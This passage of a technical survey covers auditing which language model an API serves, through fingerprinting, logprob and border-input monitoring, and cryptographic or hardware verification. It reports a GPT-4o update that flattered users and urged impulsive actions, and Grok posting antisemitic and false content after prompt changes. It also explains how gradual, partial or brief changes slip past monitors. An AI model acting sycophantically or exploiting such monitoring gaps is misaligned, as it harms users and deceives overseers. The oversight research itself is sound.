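LLMmap, run with an updated list of models, gave the wrong name for 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%). For three more, it gave the right name, but the signature was unusually far from the official one. In a controlled test with known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so errors at those rates would not explain 11 failures.

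LLMmap's model labels are less reliable than the finding that an endpoint differs from the official one. LLMmap labelled GPT-5 from two of the resellers as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, solved only 3% of these problems in the researchers' own test, so a 9-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have produced the resellers' answers. LLMmap may have matched a model or configuration missing from its list to the nearest signature on the list. In two other cases, it labelled a "mini" model as the larger version, which a reseller would have little reason to substitute.

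LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, even though accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% at the official API to about 37% at the resellers. The researchers suggest that the resellers may be serving the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

The researchers also ran the Hamming test against the official APIs, and it rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the test found no difference at any of the three resellers on AIME, but it found differences at two resellers on graduate-level science questions and at all three on harmful requests. In the controlled test, it missed 19% of substitutions.

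The researchers use the term "deceptive model claim" for cases where a reseller advertises one model but the fingerprint matches another. They explain that the term does not establish intent. A reseller may itself be buying from another reseller and not know what it is selling. The three services gave nearly the same results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A shared supplier could explain this, but the audit couldn't establish that they had one.

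### Developers' checks of other hosts

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can serve the model under the same name, and if they serve it badly, the developer's reputation may suffer. Moonshot AI therefore checks other companies' versions of its Kimi models. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes Kimi K2's performance as inconsistent across providers and gives test results to help users choose one.

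The check focuses on tool calls, where a model asks a program to do something such as search a database. One version, documented in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the host's tool calls with those of the official API. It computes an F1 score for whether the host's model calls a tool when the official API does. Suppose the official API calls a tool on 100 prompts, and the host calls one on 90 of these and on 10 others. Then 90% of the host's calls are expected, and the host makes 90% of the expected calls. The F1 score combines these two figures and is 0.9. The check also measures whether each call has the required format.

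Moonshot released a broader version with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It first tests whether a host enforces the right sampling settings, then runs benchmarks that reveal particular faults, according to *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Long mathematics problems, for example, can expose quantization damage or memory errors that don't show up in short answers. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it is far less suited to frequent checks than a few hundred one-word questions.

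Moonshot AI began this work after users reported strange benchmark scores. It traced many of these to wrong sampling settings, and its API now fixes the temperature at 1.0 when the model is reasoning. But it also found widespread and harder to explain differences between its own API and other hosts.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the official results on Moonshot's check by running Kimi K2 with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. It recommends using copies of the model with updated chat templates. A chat template is a file that turns a conversation and a list of tools into the text the model reads. A host could therefore serve the right weights at full precision and still fail the check because of an old template.

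A developer has an advantage over an outside auditor because it knows how it meant the model to run. But Moonshot has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it ranks. Publishing the prompts and code lets a host repeat the tests and dispute the result.

### Which host is faithful?

Comparing two hosts can show that they differ, but not which one is right. Zhang and colleagues compared hosts of three open models using IRIS's random-output prompts, without a trusted copy of any model. They could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs, all except two hosts of Llama 3.3 70B that both advertised 16-bit weights.

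Lower precision seems to explain some of the differences. The test distinguished DeepInfra's 4-bit copy of a DeepSeek model from another provider's 8-bit copy with a ROC AUC of 0.97. But it also perfectly separated two hosts of Mistral Nemo that both advertised 8-bit weights. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to low-level software, though they did not test that explanation. A hidden system prompt or a different chat template could also be responsible. Agreement among most hosts wouldn't show which output is correct, because several hosts might use the same outdated template.

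Even the developer's own endpoint may not behave like the published weights. *API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit of endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. It notes that the Qwen developer's endpoint appeared to apply a presence penalty, a setting that discourages the model from reusing words. An auditor who compares that endpoint with the downloaded weights, run without the penalty, could wrongly accuse the developer of serving a different model.

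They solve this by deciding in advance which configurations count as honest. They run a local copy of the model with 16 to 19 combinations of temperature, penalties, precision and other settings. For each audit, they adjust the local copy's temperature to fit the whole batch of replies, then count the replies that still look very unlikely. They flag an endpoint only if it has more such replies than any of the accepted configurations would normally produce.

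With 200 replies per audit, this method flagged ordinary endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Removing the penalties from the accepted list raised the share of short-reply audits that flagged the Qwen developer's endpoint from 3.5% to 27%. The researchers classed 26 endpoints as ordinary, based on the providers' descriptions and a short test of the temperature setting. If any of these endpoints was secretly using another model, some of the flags counted as false alarms were correct.

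The choice of accepted settings also determines what counts as misconduct. One host openly adds its own system prompt to Qwen, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Three hosts that openly used 4-bit weights for the same model almost always passed. A customer might care much more about the lower precision than about the added system prompt.

Accepting more configurations also makes it easier for a dishonest provider to substitute another model undetected. If a provider diverted 10% of requests to the previous Qwen release, the method detected this in only 33% of audits with short replies, although it detected most other substitutes much more often. It detected the diversion in almost no audits, even with 400 replies, when the previous release's replies were long and came from the developer's own platform.

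## Monitoring over time and disclosed incidents

A survey shows how endpoints differ at one moment. Learning how often an endpoint changes requires testing it repeatedly for months, which until recently was too expensive for outsiders to do on a large scale.

### Tracking with benchmarks

Early attempts at monitoring used benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), compared versions of ChatGPT on several of them. Chauvin and colleagues note in their logprob paper that this approach takes thousands of queries. The ChatGPT versions were also publicly known to differ, so the comparison measured how much behaviour changed between them and did not test whether any one version stayed the same.

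DailyBench, which Jacob Phillips released in 2025, did monitor continuously. It ran a version of the HELM Lite benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. At $1 per model per day, monitoring 189 endpoints for a year would cost about $69,000, compared with about $26 for logprob tracking at the $0.14 per endpoint per year that Chauvin and colleagues calculate.

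### Four months of hourly logprobs

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. Only the providers knew when the endpoints changed, so the researchers could not measure how many of their alarms were false or how many changes they missed.

They therefore chose a strict alarm rule. Their program reports a change between two adjacent 24-hour windows only if the difference in average logprobs is at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and is also greater than 1.0. The second condition prevents alarms for small shifts on very steady endpoints, where 12 standard deviations may be tiny.

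The caution is due to the number of tests, about 375,000 hourly comparisons over 42.8 endpoint-years. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 37 false alarms, as many as the total number of changes the study reports.

The rule is much less sensitive than the method is in the laboratory. A difference of 1.0 means that the average token on the list has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The rule would not flag a shift of 0.095 in every token's logprob, though a laboratory test could easily detect it. The rule is also less sensitive to short-lived changes, because a six-hour change affects only a quarter of a 24-hour average.

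The program flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Changes | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 |
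| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 0.86 | 42.8 |

At the overall rate, a three-month experiment on one endpoint has roughly a one-in-five chance of spanning a change large enough for this rule to flag. The rates for single providers are much less certain. OpenAI's observed rate of zero, for example, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. Two of the 37 changes occurred on free endpoints whose paid counterparts changed in the same way, so there may have been fewer than 37 separate events.

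Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This partly reflects which endpoints the researchers tracked, but the rates also differ. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own models, had one change in 9.7 endpoint-years, while the other eight providers had 36 in 33.1. Chauvin and colleagues note that users might expect an open-weight model to be more stable. However, a host can still change the rest of the system when the weights are public.

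Some alarms may have harmless causes. On a free Chutes endpoint for DeepHermes-3, the tokens in the replies changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, which converts between text and tokens. On Crusoe's endpoint for DeepSeek-R1-0528, however, a different token became the most probable one, so the model's predictions themselves had changed.

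The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of these answers confirms or rules out a particular alarm.

### Daily tests with border inputs

In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues ran B3IT, their border-input test for endpoints that return only text. They searched 93 endpoints for border inputs and monitored the 53 on which they found at least one. They normally used five prompts per endpoint, collecting 50 reference answers to each prompt and then sending it three times a day for 23 days. At the average price they report, the daily tests on all 53 endpoints would have cost about seven cents in total.

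They counted a change only if the average total variation distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for an equal period. With only three answers per prompt, a single day's result is unreliable, so requiring several days filters out flukes. The rule also excludes any change that a provider reverses within a few days, or that happens just after the study begins or just before it ends.

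The threshold also makes large changes easier to detect. A change that only breaks an even tie between two tokens gives a distance of about 0.5, which may fall on either side of the threshold. A replacement model that answers with different tokens gives a distance close to 1.

Eight endpoints met the criterion, which corresponds to about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. This is nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, but eight is a small number and the studies covered different endpoints and periods.

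One of the eight alarms matches a public notice. The provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on January 29, 2026, according to its changelog. Despite the notice, Chauvin describes the switch as silent for anyone with a program already running.

B3IT could show only that the answers had changed. An identification tool with both models on its list should have been able to name the replacement, but nobody tested this.

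On January 23, Together AI redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1. B3IT detected changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other providers, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that these providers may have made the same swap.

### Incidents that companies have explained

The cause of most of these alarms is unknown. For disclosed incidents, the company has said what changed and when, but neither monitoring study covered the affected services. The last two columns of this table are therefore inferences from how the tests work.

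| Incident | What changed | Identification | Change detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Routing, server settings and sampling code | The correct Claude model | A change, if enough test requests reached faulty servers |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | The model, then the system prompt, then the model again | GPT-4o throughout | Up to three changes in ChatGPT |
| Grok on X, February, May and July 2025 | Instructions to the model | Grok throughout | A change on X, if the test ran in time |
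| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Reasoning effort, stored reasoning and system prompt | The correct Claude model | A change in the app, but none in the API |

The first incident involved three overlapping faults at Anthropic. From August 5, 2025, the company misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 25, a wrong setting on its TPU servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong, so an English answer might include Thai or Chinese characters. New sampling code also triggered a compiler bug that sometimes made the server drop the most probable token.

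Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

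An identification tool would almost certainly have named the right model throughout, since the weights hadn't changed. The three faults would have affected change detectors differently. A test that checks only the first token would miss a stray Thai word in the middle of an answer. The compiler bug could affect the first token, but it appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, which would look much like serving noise to an outside tester.

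Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. An outsider could look for evidence against this claim by comparing answers from busy and quiet hours. But serving noise also depends on load, so a small difference would not show that the company had deliberately reduced quality.

### Changes that reach only some requests

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests. If a share $f$ of requests goes to faulty servers and the routing is independent for each request, the probability that $n$ test requests all miss them is

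$$(1-f)^n$$

The table gives this probability for the three requests that B3IT sends per prompt and for its usual total of 15 requests, at three rates that Anthropic reported. The lowest of these rates is the peak rate on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude.

| Share affected | 3 requests | 15 requests | Requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one affected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
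| 16% | 0.59 | 0.07 | 18 |
| 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 373 |
| 0.18% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1,663 |

Even in the worst hour, three requests would more likely than not have missed the fault. Fifteen would usually have returned at least one affected answer if each had been routed independently, but Anthropic's "sticky" routing tends to send follow-up requests to the same server. If all 15 requests go to the same server, the probability of missing the fault is 0.84 instead of 0.07, and in the other 16% of cases every answer comes from a faulty server.

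A tester may receive an affected answer without recognising it. If the wrong server breaks a tie between two tokens, it still returns one of the two the tester expects. Even a token that never appeared in the reference would have little effect by itself. With five evenly tied prompts and no change, the average distance in B3IT is about 0.25. One unfamiliar token among the 15 answers would typically raise it to no more than 0.3, far below the threshold of 0.5.

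The live rule for logprob tracking would have a similar problem. If 16% of requests went to a different server all day, the daily average would move by only 16% of the difference between the servers. The average token's logprob would have to differ by more than 6 between the servers to move the daily average by more than 1.0. Examining the individual readings might work better, because about four of the 24 would differ visibly from the rest.

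Partial changes can also be deliberate. Ristea and Mavroudis list selective rollouts, A/B tests (in which a company gives different users different versions and compares the results), regional deployments and policies for particular accounts. In all these cases, two people can use the same model name on the same day and reach different systems. A test result that is correct for one account may therefore be wrong for others.

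A gradual rollout is especially hard to detect with a test that compares only adjacent days. If a provider moves 5% of its traffic to a new version each day, the daily average shifts by only 5% of the full difference, and logprob tracking may never raise an alarm. B3IT would have a better chance of detecting the change because it compares new answers with the original reference.

### A new GPT-4o in ChatGPT

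OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a further-trained version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. The company began rolling it out in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and all users had it by the next day. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial on their own, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

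OpenAI's update did well in standard evaluations before launch, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company did not announce the update proactively because it expected the changes to be subtle.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous model version, which took about 24 hours.

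An identification method would probably have returned "GPT-4o" at every stage, which would have been correct under OpenAI's naming. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. A sufficiently sensitive change detector with access to ChatGPT could have reported three separate changes: the new version, the new system prompt and the return to the old version.

However, the faulty version was fully in place for only about three days before the rollback began. A weekly test could have missed it, and B3IT's rule of four days on each side would probably have excluded it.

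A change detector could only have prompted someone to examine the new version; it would not have shown that the model was sycophantic. The standard evaluations measured behaviour but did not cover the part that had changed. Even an alert that didn't identify the change would have been useful to researchers who had studied GPT-4o the week before, because, as Ristea and Mavroudis note, they could not know whether their findings still applied. OpenAI's API returns a system_fingerprint field, but its values rotate too often to settle the question.

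### Grok's instructions on X

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users who tag it in posts on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes several incidents in 2025 that followed changes to Grok's instructions.

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and read the reasoning behind its answer. They found an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had added it and the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

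On May 14, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that someone had bypassed its code review process for prompt changes. The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

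In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update on the night of July 7 had reintroduced old instructions. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

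In each case, an identification tool would still have identified the model as Grok. A change detector run on X might have detected the new instructions, because adding text to a prompt shifts the model's probabilities even on unrelated questions. A test that checks only for obvious differences in the answers could easily have missed the February instruction, which concerned a single subject.

A daily test at a fixed time would have had a two-in-three chance of catching the 16-hour change in July. If the change in May lasted four hours, the chance would have been one in six. B3IT's rule would have excluded both, since neither lasted four days. In logprob tracking, a 16-hour change shifts a daily average by at most two thirds of its full size. An hourly test would have had several chances to catch each change, but it would need an alarm rule that reacts within hours.

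After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Willison, who blogs about software and AI, found that the sentence about political correctness did not appear in the history of the published prompts. Anyone relying on that history would have missed the July change. Willison suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when deploying it, because its manual process was inadequate.

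Czopek writes that Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9. Both a change detector and an identification tool should have detected that switch. Within three days, the bot on X went through this change and an earlier one that only a change detector could be expected to detect.

In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which model version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem. Regular testing might have shown when the system changed, but tests of text replies alone could have missed a change to the image generator or its filters.

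### Changes inside an app

The changes to GPT-4o and Grok occurred in consumer products, where the company adds instructions and settings that API users don't receive. If a company changes only the prompt in its app, API requests can't reveal the change. xAI said that the July update to Grok did not affect other services built on its models, so an API monitor should have detected no change while the bot on X was posting antisemitic comments.

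Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from 2026. Claude Code is a tool in which Claude writes and edits software, and users had complained that its answers were getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products and found that the API was unaffected:

- On March 4, it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It explained the change in the app, but users objected, and it reversed the decision on April 7.
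- On March 26, it introduced a feature to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug instead cleared it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added strict length limits to the system prompt. It removed them four days later, after a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one test.

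As in 2025, users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like general, inconsistent deterioration. At first, neither internal use of the product nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments also hid the reasoning bug from Anthropic's engineers.

An identification tool would probably have named the correct model throughout. Sun and colleagues found that a 100-word limit barely reduced their classifier's accuracy, so the new length limits should not have hidden the model's style. An API monitor would have correctly reported that the API had not changed, but that would have been of little help to someone using Claude Code.

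The tester could send prompts through the app instead, but the most sensitive methods would be hard to use there. Consumer apps generally don't let users set the temperature, limit a reply to one token or see logprobs. They may also add earlier conversations or stored facts about the user to the prompt, which makes answers vary even without an update.

The test would also have to reproduce the conditions in which the fault appears. A single question in a new Claude Code session could reveal a different effort setting or system prompt, but not the reasoning bug. A tester would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it for several turns to find that bug.

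## Evidence that providers supply about their own models

A provider can look up which weights, software and settings it is running, but an outside tester has to infer them from the model's answers. A provider that wants its customers to know what is running can label each reply, make its answers exactly repeatable, or supply evidence that others can check without having to trust the provider.

### Dated names and reported fingerprints

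The simplest label is a dated model name. OpenAI describes names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as fixed versions, whereas the plain name gpt-4o can move to a newer one. A dated name identifies the model, but customers have to trust the provider that it is accurate. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it fixes the name but not the rest of the configuration, and that customers cannot check whether the configuration has changed. Some hosts also change the weights behind a versioned name. Together AI, for example, redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model.

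OpenAI's API returns a system_fingerprint field with each reply, and OpenAI advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that the underlying system has changed. To test whether the field is steady enough for this, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one prompt to six model names from March 11 to May 10, 2026. They made 69,600 requests in batches of 100 from one account, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the number that determines a program's random choices).

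| Model name | Distinct values | Share of the commonest value |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Even for the model name with the most stable values, two replies picked at random from the two months would have different values at least four times out of five, so a monitor that treated every difference as a model change would be useless.

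The requests never varied, so the variation must come from OpenAI's side. The configuration OpenAI reports keeps rotating, even under dated names. This doesn't show that the weights or the model's behaviour changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the field covers, and different hardware or a new software version might be enough to alter it. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, which counting field values can't establish. When Chauvin and colleagues tracked the logprobs of 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025, they flagged no changes. They covered a different period and used a strict alarm rule, but their result is what one would expect if most of these configurations behave almost alike.

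The field is more useful for identification. The plain name gpt-4o shared 121 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or 94% of the dated version's values. This fits OpenAI's documentation, in which the plain name pointed to that version at the time. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no values with any other name. A customer with a list of known values could therefore often tell which version OpenAI says it served. But OpenAI has deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API omits it.

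### Making answers exactly repeatable

A provider can also remove the serving noise that makes changes hard to detect. Thinking Machines Lab did this with batch-invariant kernels, whose results don't depend on server load. In a language model, normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention all add up long lists of numbers. Standard kernels split these sums into pieces to keep the whole GPU busy.

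To combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard attention kernel might split them into four pieces of 250 tokens at one load and a different number of pieces at another. The lab's kernel instead fixes the piece length. With a length of 256, it always makes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232. For matrix multiplication, the lab uses one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which reduces speed by about 20%.

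Without this noise, a tester doesn't need a two-sample test, because even one different token in the answer to the same question at temperature zero means that something has changed. Identical text is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since a small change in the weights can leave every token the same. Identical logprobs would be stronger evidence. These comparisons don't identify the model unless someone also runs a trusted copy on the same hardware and software.

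Deterministic inference has quickly become faster. The lab's kernels added about 62% to the running time, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, another program for serving models. This mode also accepts a seed with each request, so answers are repeatable at higher temperatures too. LMSYS still recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

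One reason not to use batch-invariant kernels for all customers is that a single request needing a repeatable answer can slow down everyone else's. *LLM-42* reports an experiment in which a server handled 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching the whole batch to batch-invariant kernels for that request cut the server's throughput by 56%.

Two papers from the second half of 2026 reduce the slowdown further. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to controlled sizes so that ordinary fast kernels give repeatable answers, and reports 15% to 324% more output than with batch-invariant inference. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the noise enters when the server chooses among them according to the load. It fixes the few values that determine this choice. On two models, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times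 as long per token as standard software, while the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The guarantee holds only while those values stay the same, so a provider that retuned them for new traffic could change the logprobs without changing the model.

Besides varying the batch size, a busy server may process a long prompt in one go or in chunks, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM gave exactly the same logits under such variations. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four setups gave identical logits every time. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. Even when only the batch varied, their logits matched in 193 to 256 of 296 cases.

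Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch may be harmless for the intended use, so it is not necessarily a bug. But a customer who had been promised exact repeatability would think the model had changed. Qin and colleagues' own server, which comes with a formal proof of repeatability, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it is slower than standard software.

### Checking tokens against a trusted copy

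Exact repeatability requires the provider and the checker to run the same software on the same kind of hardware. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces Token-DiFR, a method that tolerates some noise. It relies on a sampling method that many servers use. The server draws a random number $g_i$ for each candidate token, multiplies it by the temperature $T$, adds the result to the token's logit $\ell_i$, and outputs the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers.

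The checker needs the weights, the prompt, the reply and the seed. It feeds the prompt and the reply through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the reply, and works out which token $\hat{t}$ should have won at each position. If the provider returned a different token $t^*$, the score is the gap between their totals:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

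Suppose the temperature is 1, and two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5 and random numbers of 0.1 and 0.5. Adding each logit to its random number gives 2.1 and 2.0, so the provider should return the first token. If it returned the second, the gap is only 0.1, which rounding could explain, though it could hardly explain a gap of 3. The checker caps very large gaps and averages the results over many tokens.

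When the provider is honest, over 98% of tokens match exactly. The table gives the ROC AUC for detecting four deviations in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The accepted runs came from two kinds of GPU. The cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
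| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The small temperature change was hard to detect because the accepted runs already differed from one another. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method also detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens. The rank test of Zhu and colleagues could not detect 8-bit weights reliably, but it worked without a seed.

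At temperature zero, sampling uses no random numbers, so anyone with the weights can check a provider without its help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this with five hosts of Llama-3.1-8B, using 2,000 prompts. Groq's divergence score was close to that of the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched that of the 8-bit weights it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high score therefore shows that a host departs from the reference, but not how it departs or which model it may have substituted.

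The main limitation is that checking a model requires its weights. Customers can check hosts of open models, and a company such as OpenAI could check its own servers, but its customers could not.

### Records of the computation

Tokens reveal little about the computation behind them, since a slightly altered model usually picks the same ones. A provider can reveal more by sending some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer alone produces 4,096 numbers for each token, or 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, reduce this to 258 bytes:

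1. Every 32 tokens, the provider's server finds the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
2. It computes a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, each of which consists of a position and a value. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, so it takes up less space than the points.
3. It sends the coefficients along with the reply.
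4. A checker with the weights runs the prompt and reply through its own copy, finds the 128 largest activations, and compares them with the values from the polynomial.

The checker counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. A reply fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Replies from a different model had at least 125, and replies produced under a hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67.

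This leaves a wide margin for detecting swapped models and new system prompts, but only a small one for distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic. Ong and colleagues also expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. TOPLOC is therefore better at confirming that a provider runs the named model than at detecting small changes. Activation-DiFR, a related method from Karvonen and colleagues, is more sensitive. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC to detect an 8-bit cache.

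Both methods check that the activations match the text, but not that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining activation checks with Token-DiFR.

TOPLOC adds about 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider and is already in use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model with the help of computers that the developers do not control, using TOPLOC to check their work up to 100 times faster than they produce it. The checker still has to rerun the model, which requires a GPU. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that avoids this and, on LLaMA2, adds 0.97% to the running time for the provider and 0.12% for the checker.

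### Attestation by protected hardware

Companies that keep their weights secret can't let customers rerun the model. With attestation, the hardware vouches for what is running instead. The method depends on hashes, short strings computed from a file in such a way that any change to the file gives a different string. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how it could work for a secret model, and Ristea and Mavroudis add the signing of replies:

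1. The provider starts its server in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor and GPU isolate from everything else on the machine.
2. As the server starts, the hardware measures its software, which means computing a hash of it.
3. The server loads the weights, computes their hash and adds it to the record.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains these measurements, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The report also covers the key with which the server signs its replies.
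5. The user checks the signatures, compares the software's hash with that of the published source code, and compares the weights' hash with a known value.

The server software has to be open source, because users can trust the hash of the weights only if they can inspect the code that computed it. The weights stay secret, since the hash doesn't reveal them.

This is the strongest evidence available for detecting changes, because if both hashes match last month's, the weights and the measured software are the same. Identifying the model also requires someone the user trusts to have published which hash belongs to which model, because a hash does not contain a name. An auditor could do this by testing the model inside such an environment and issuing a certificate for its hash. Customers could then confirm that they are using the model the auditor tested.

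Protection adds modest computing overhead. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran Llama-3-8B on one GPU with and without protection. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced total output by 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%. They did not test a large model spread over many GPUs, which is how companies serve their best models.

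Attestation also requires users to rely on the hardware manufacturer's integrity instead of the provider's honesty, as Cai and colleagues put it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists three conditions for this: the manufacturer must keep its master keys safe, its firmware must be sound, and the chip must not leak secrets through side channels such as timing. The protection is also available only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic serves some Claude traffic from TPUs, so attestation reports could not cover all of it. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that AI companies don't yet have the key-management systems that attestation would require at commercial scale.

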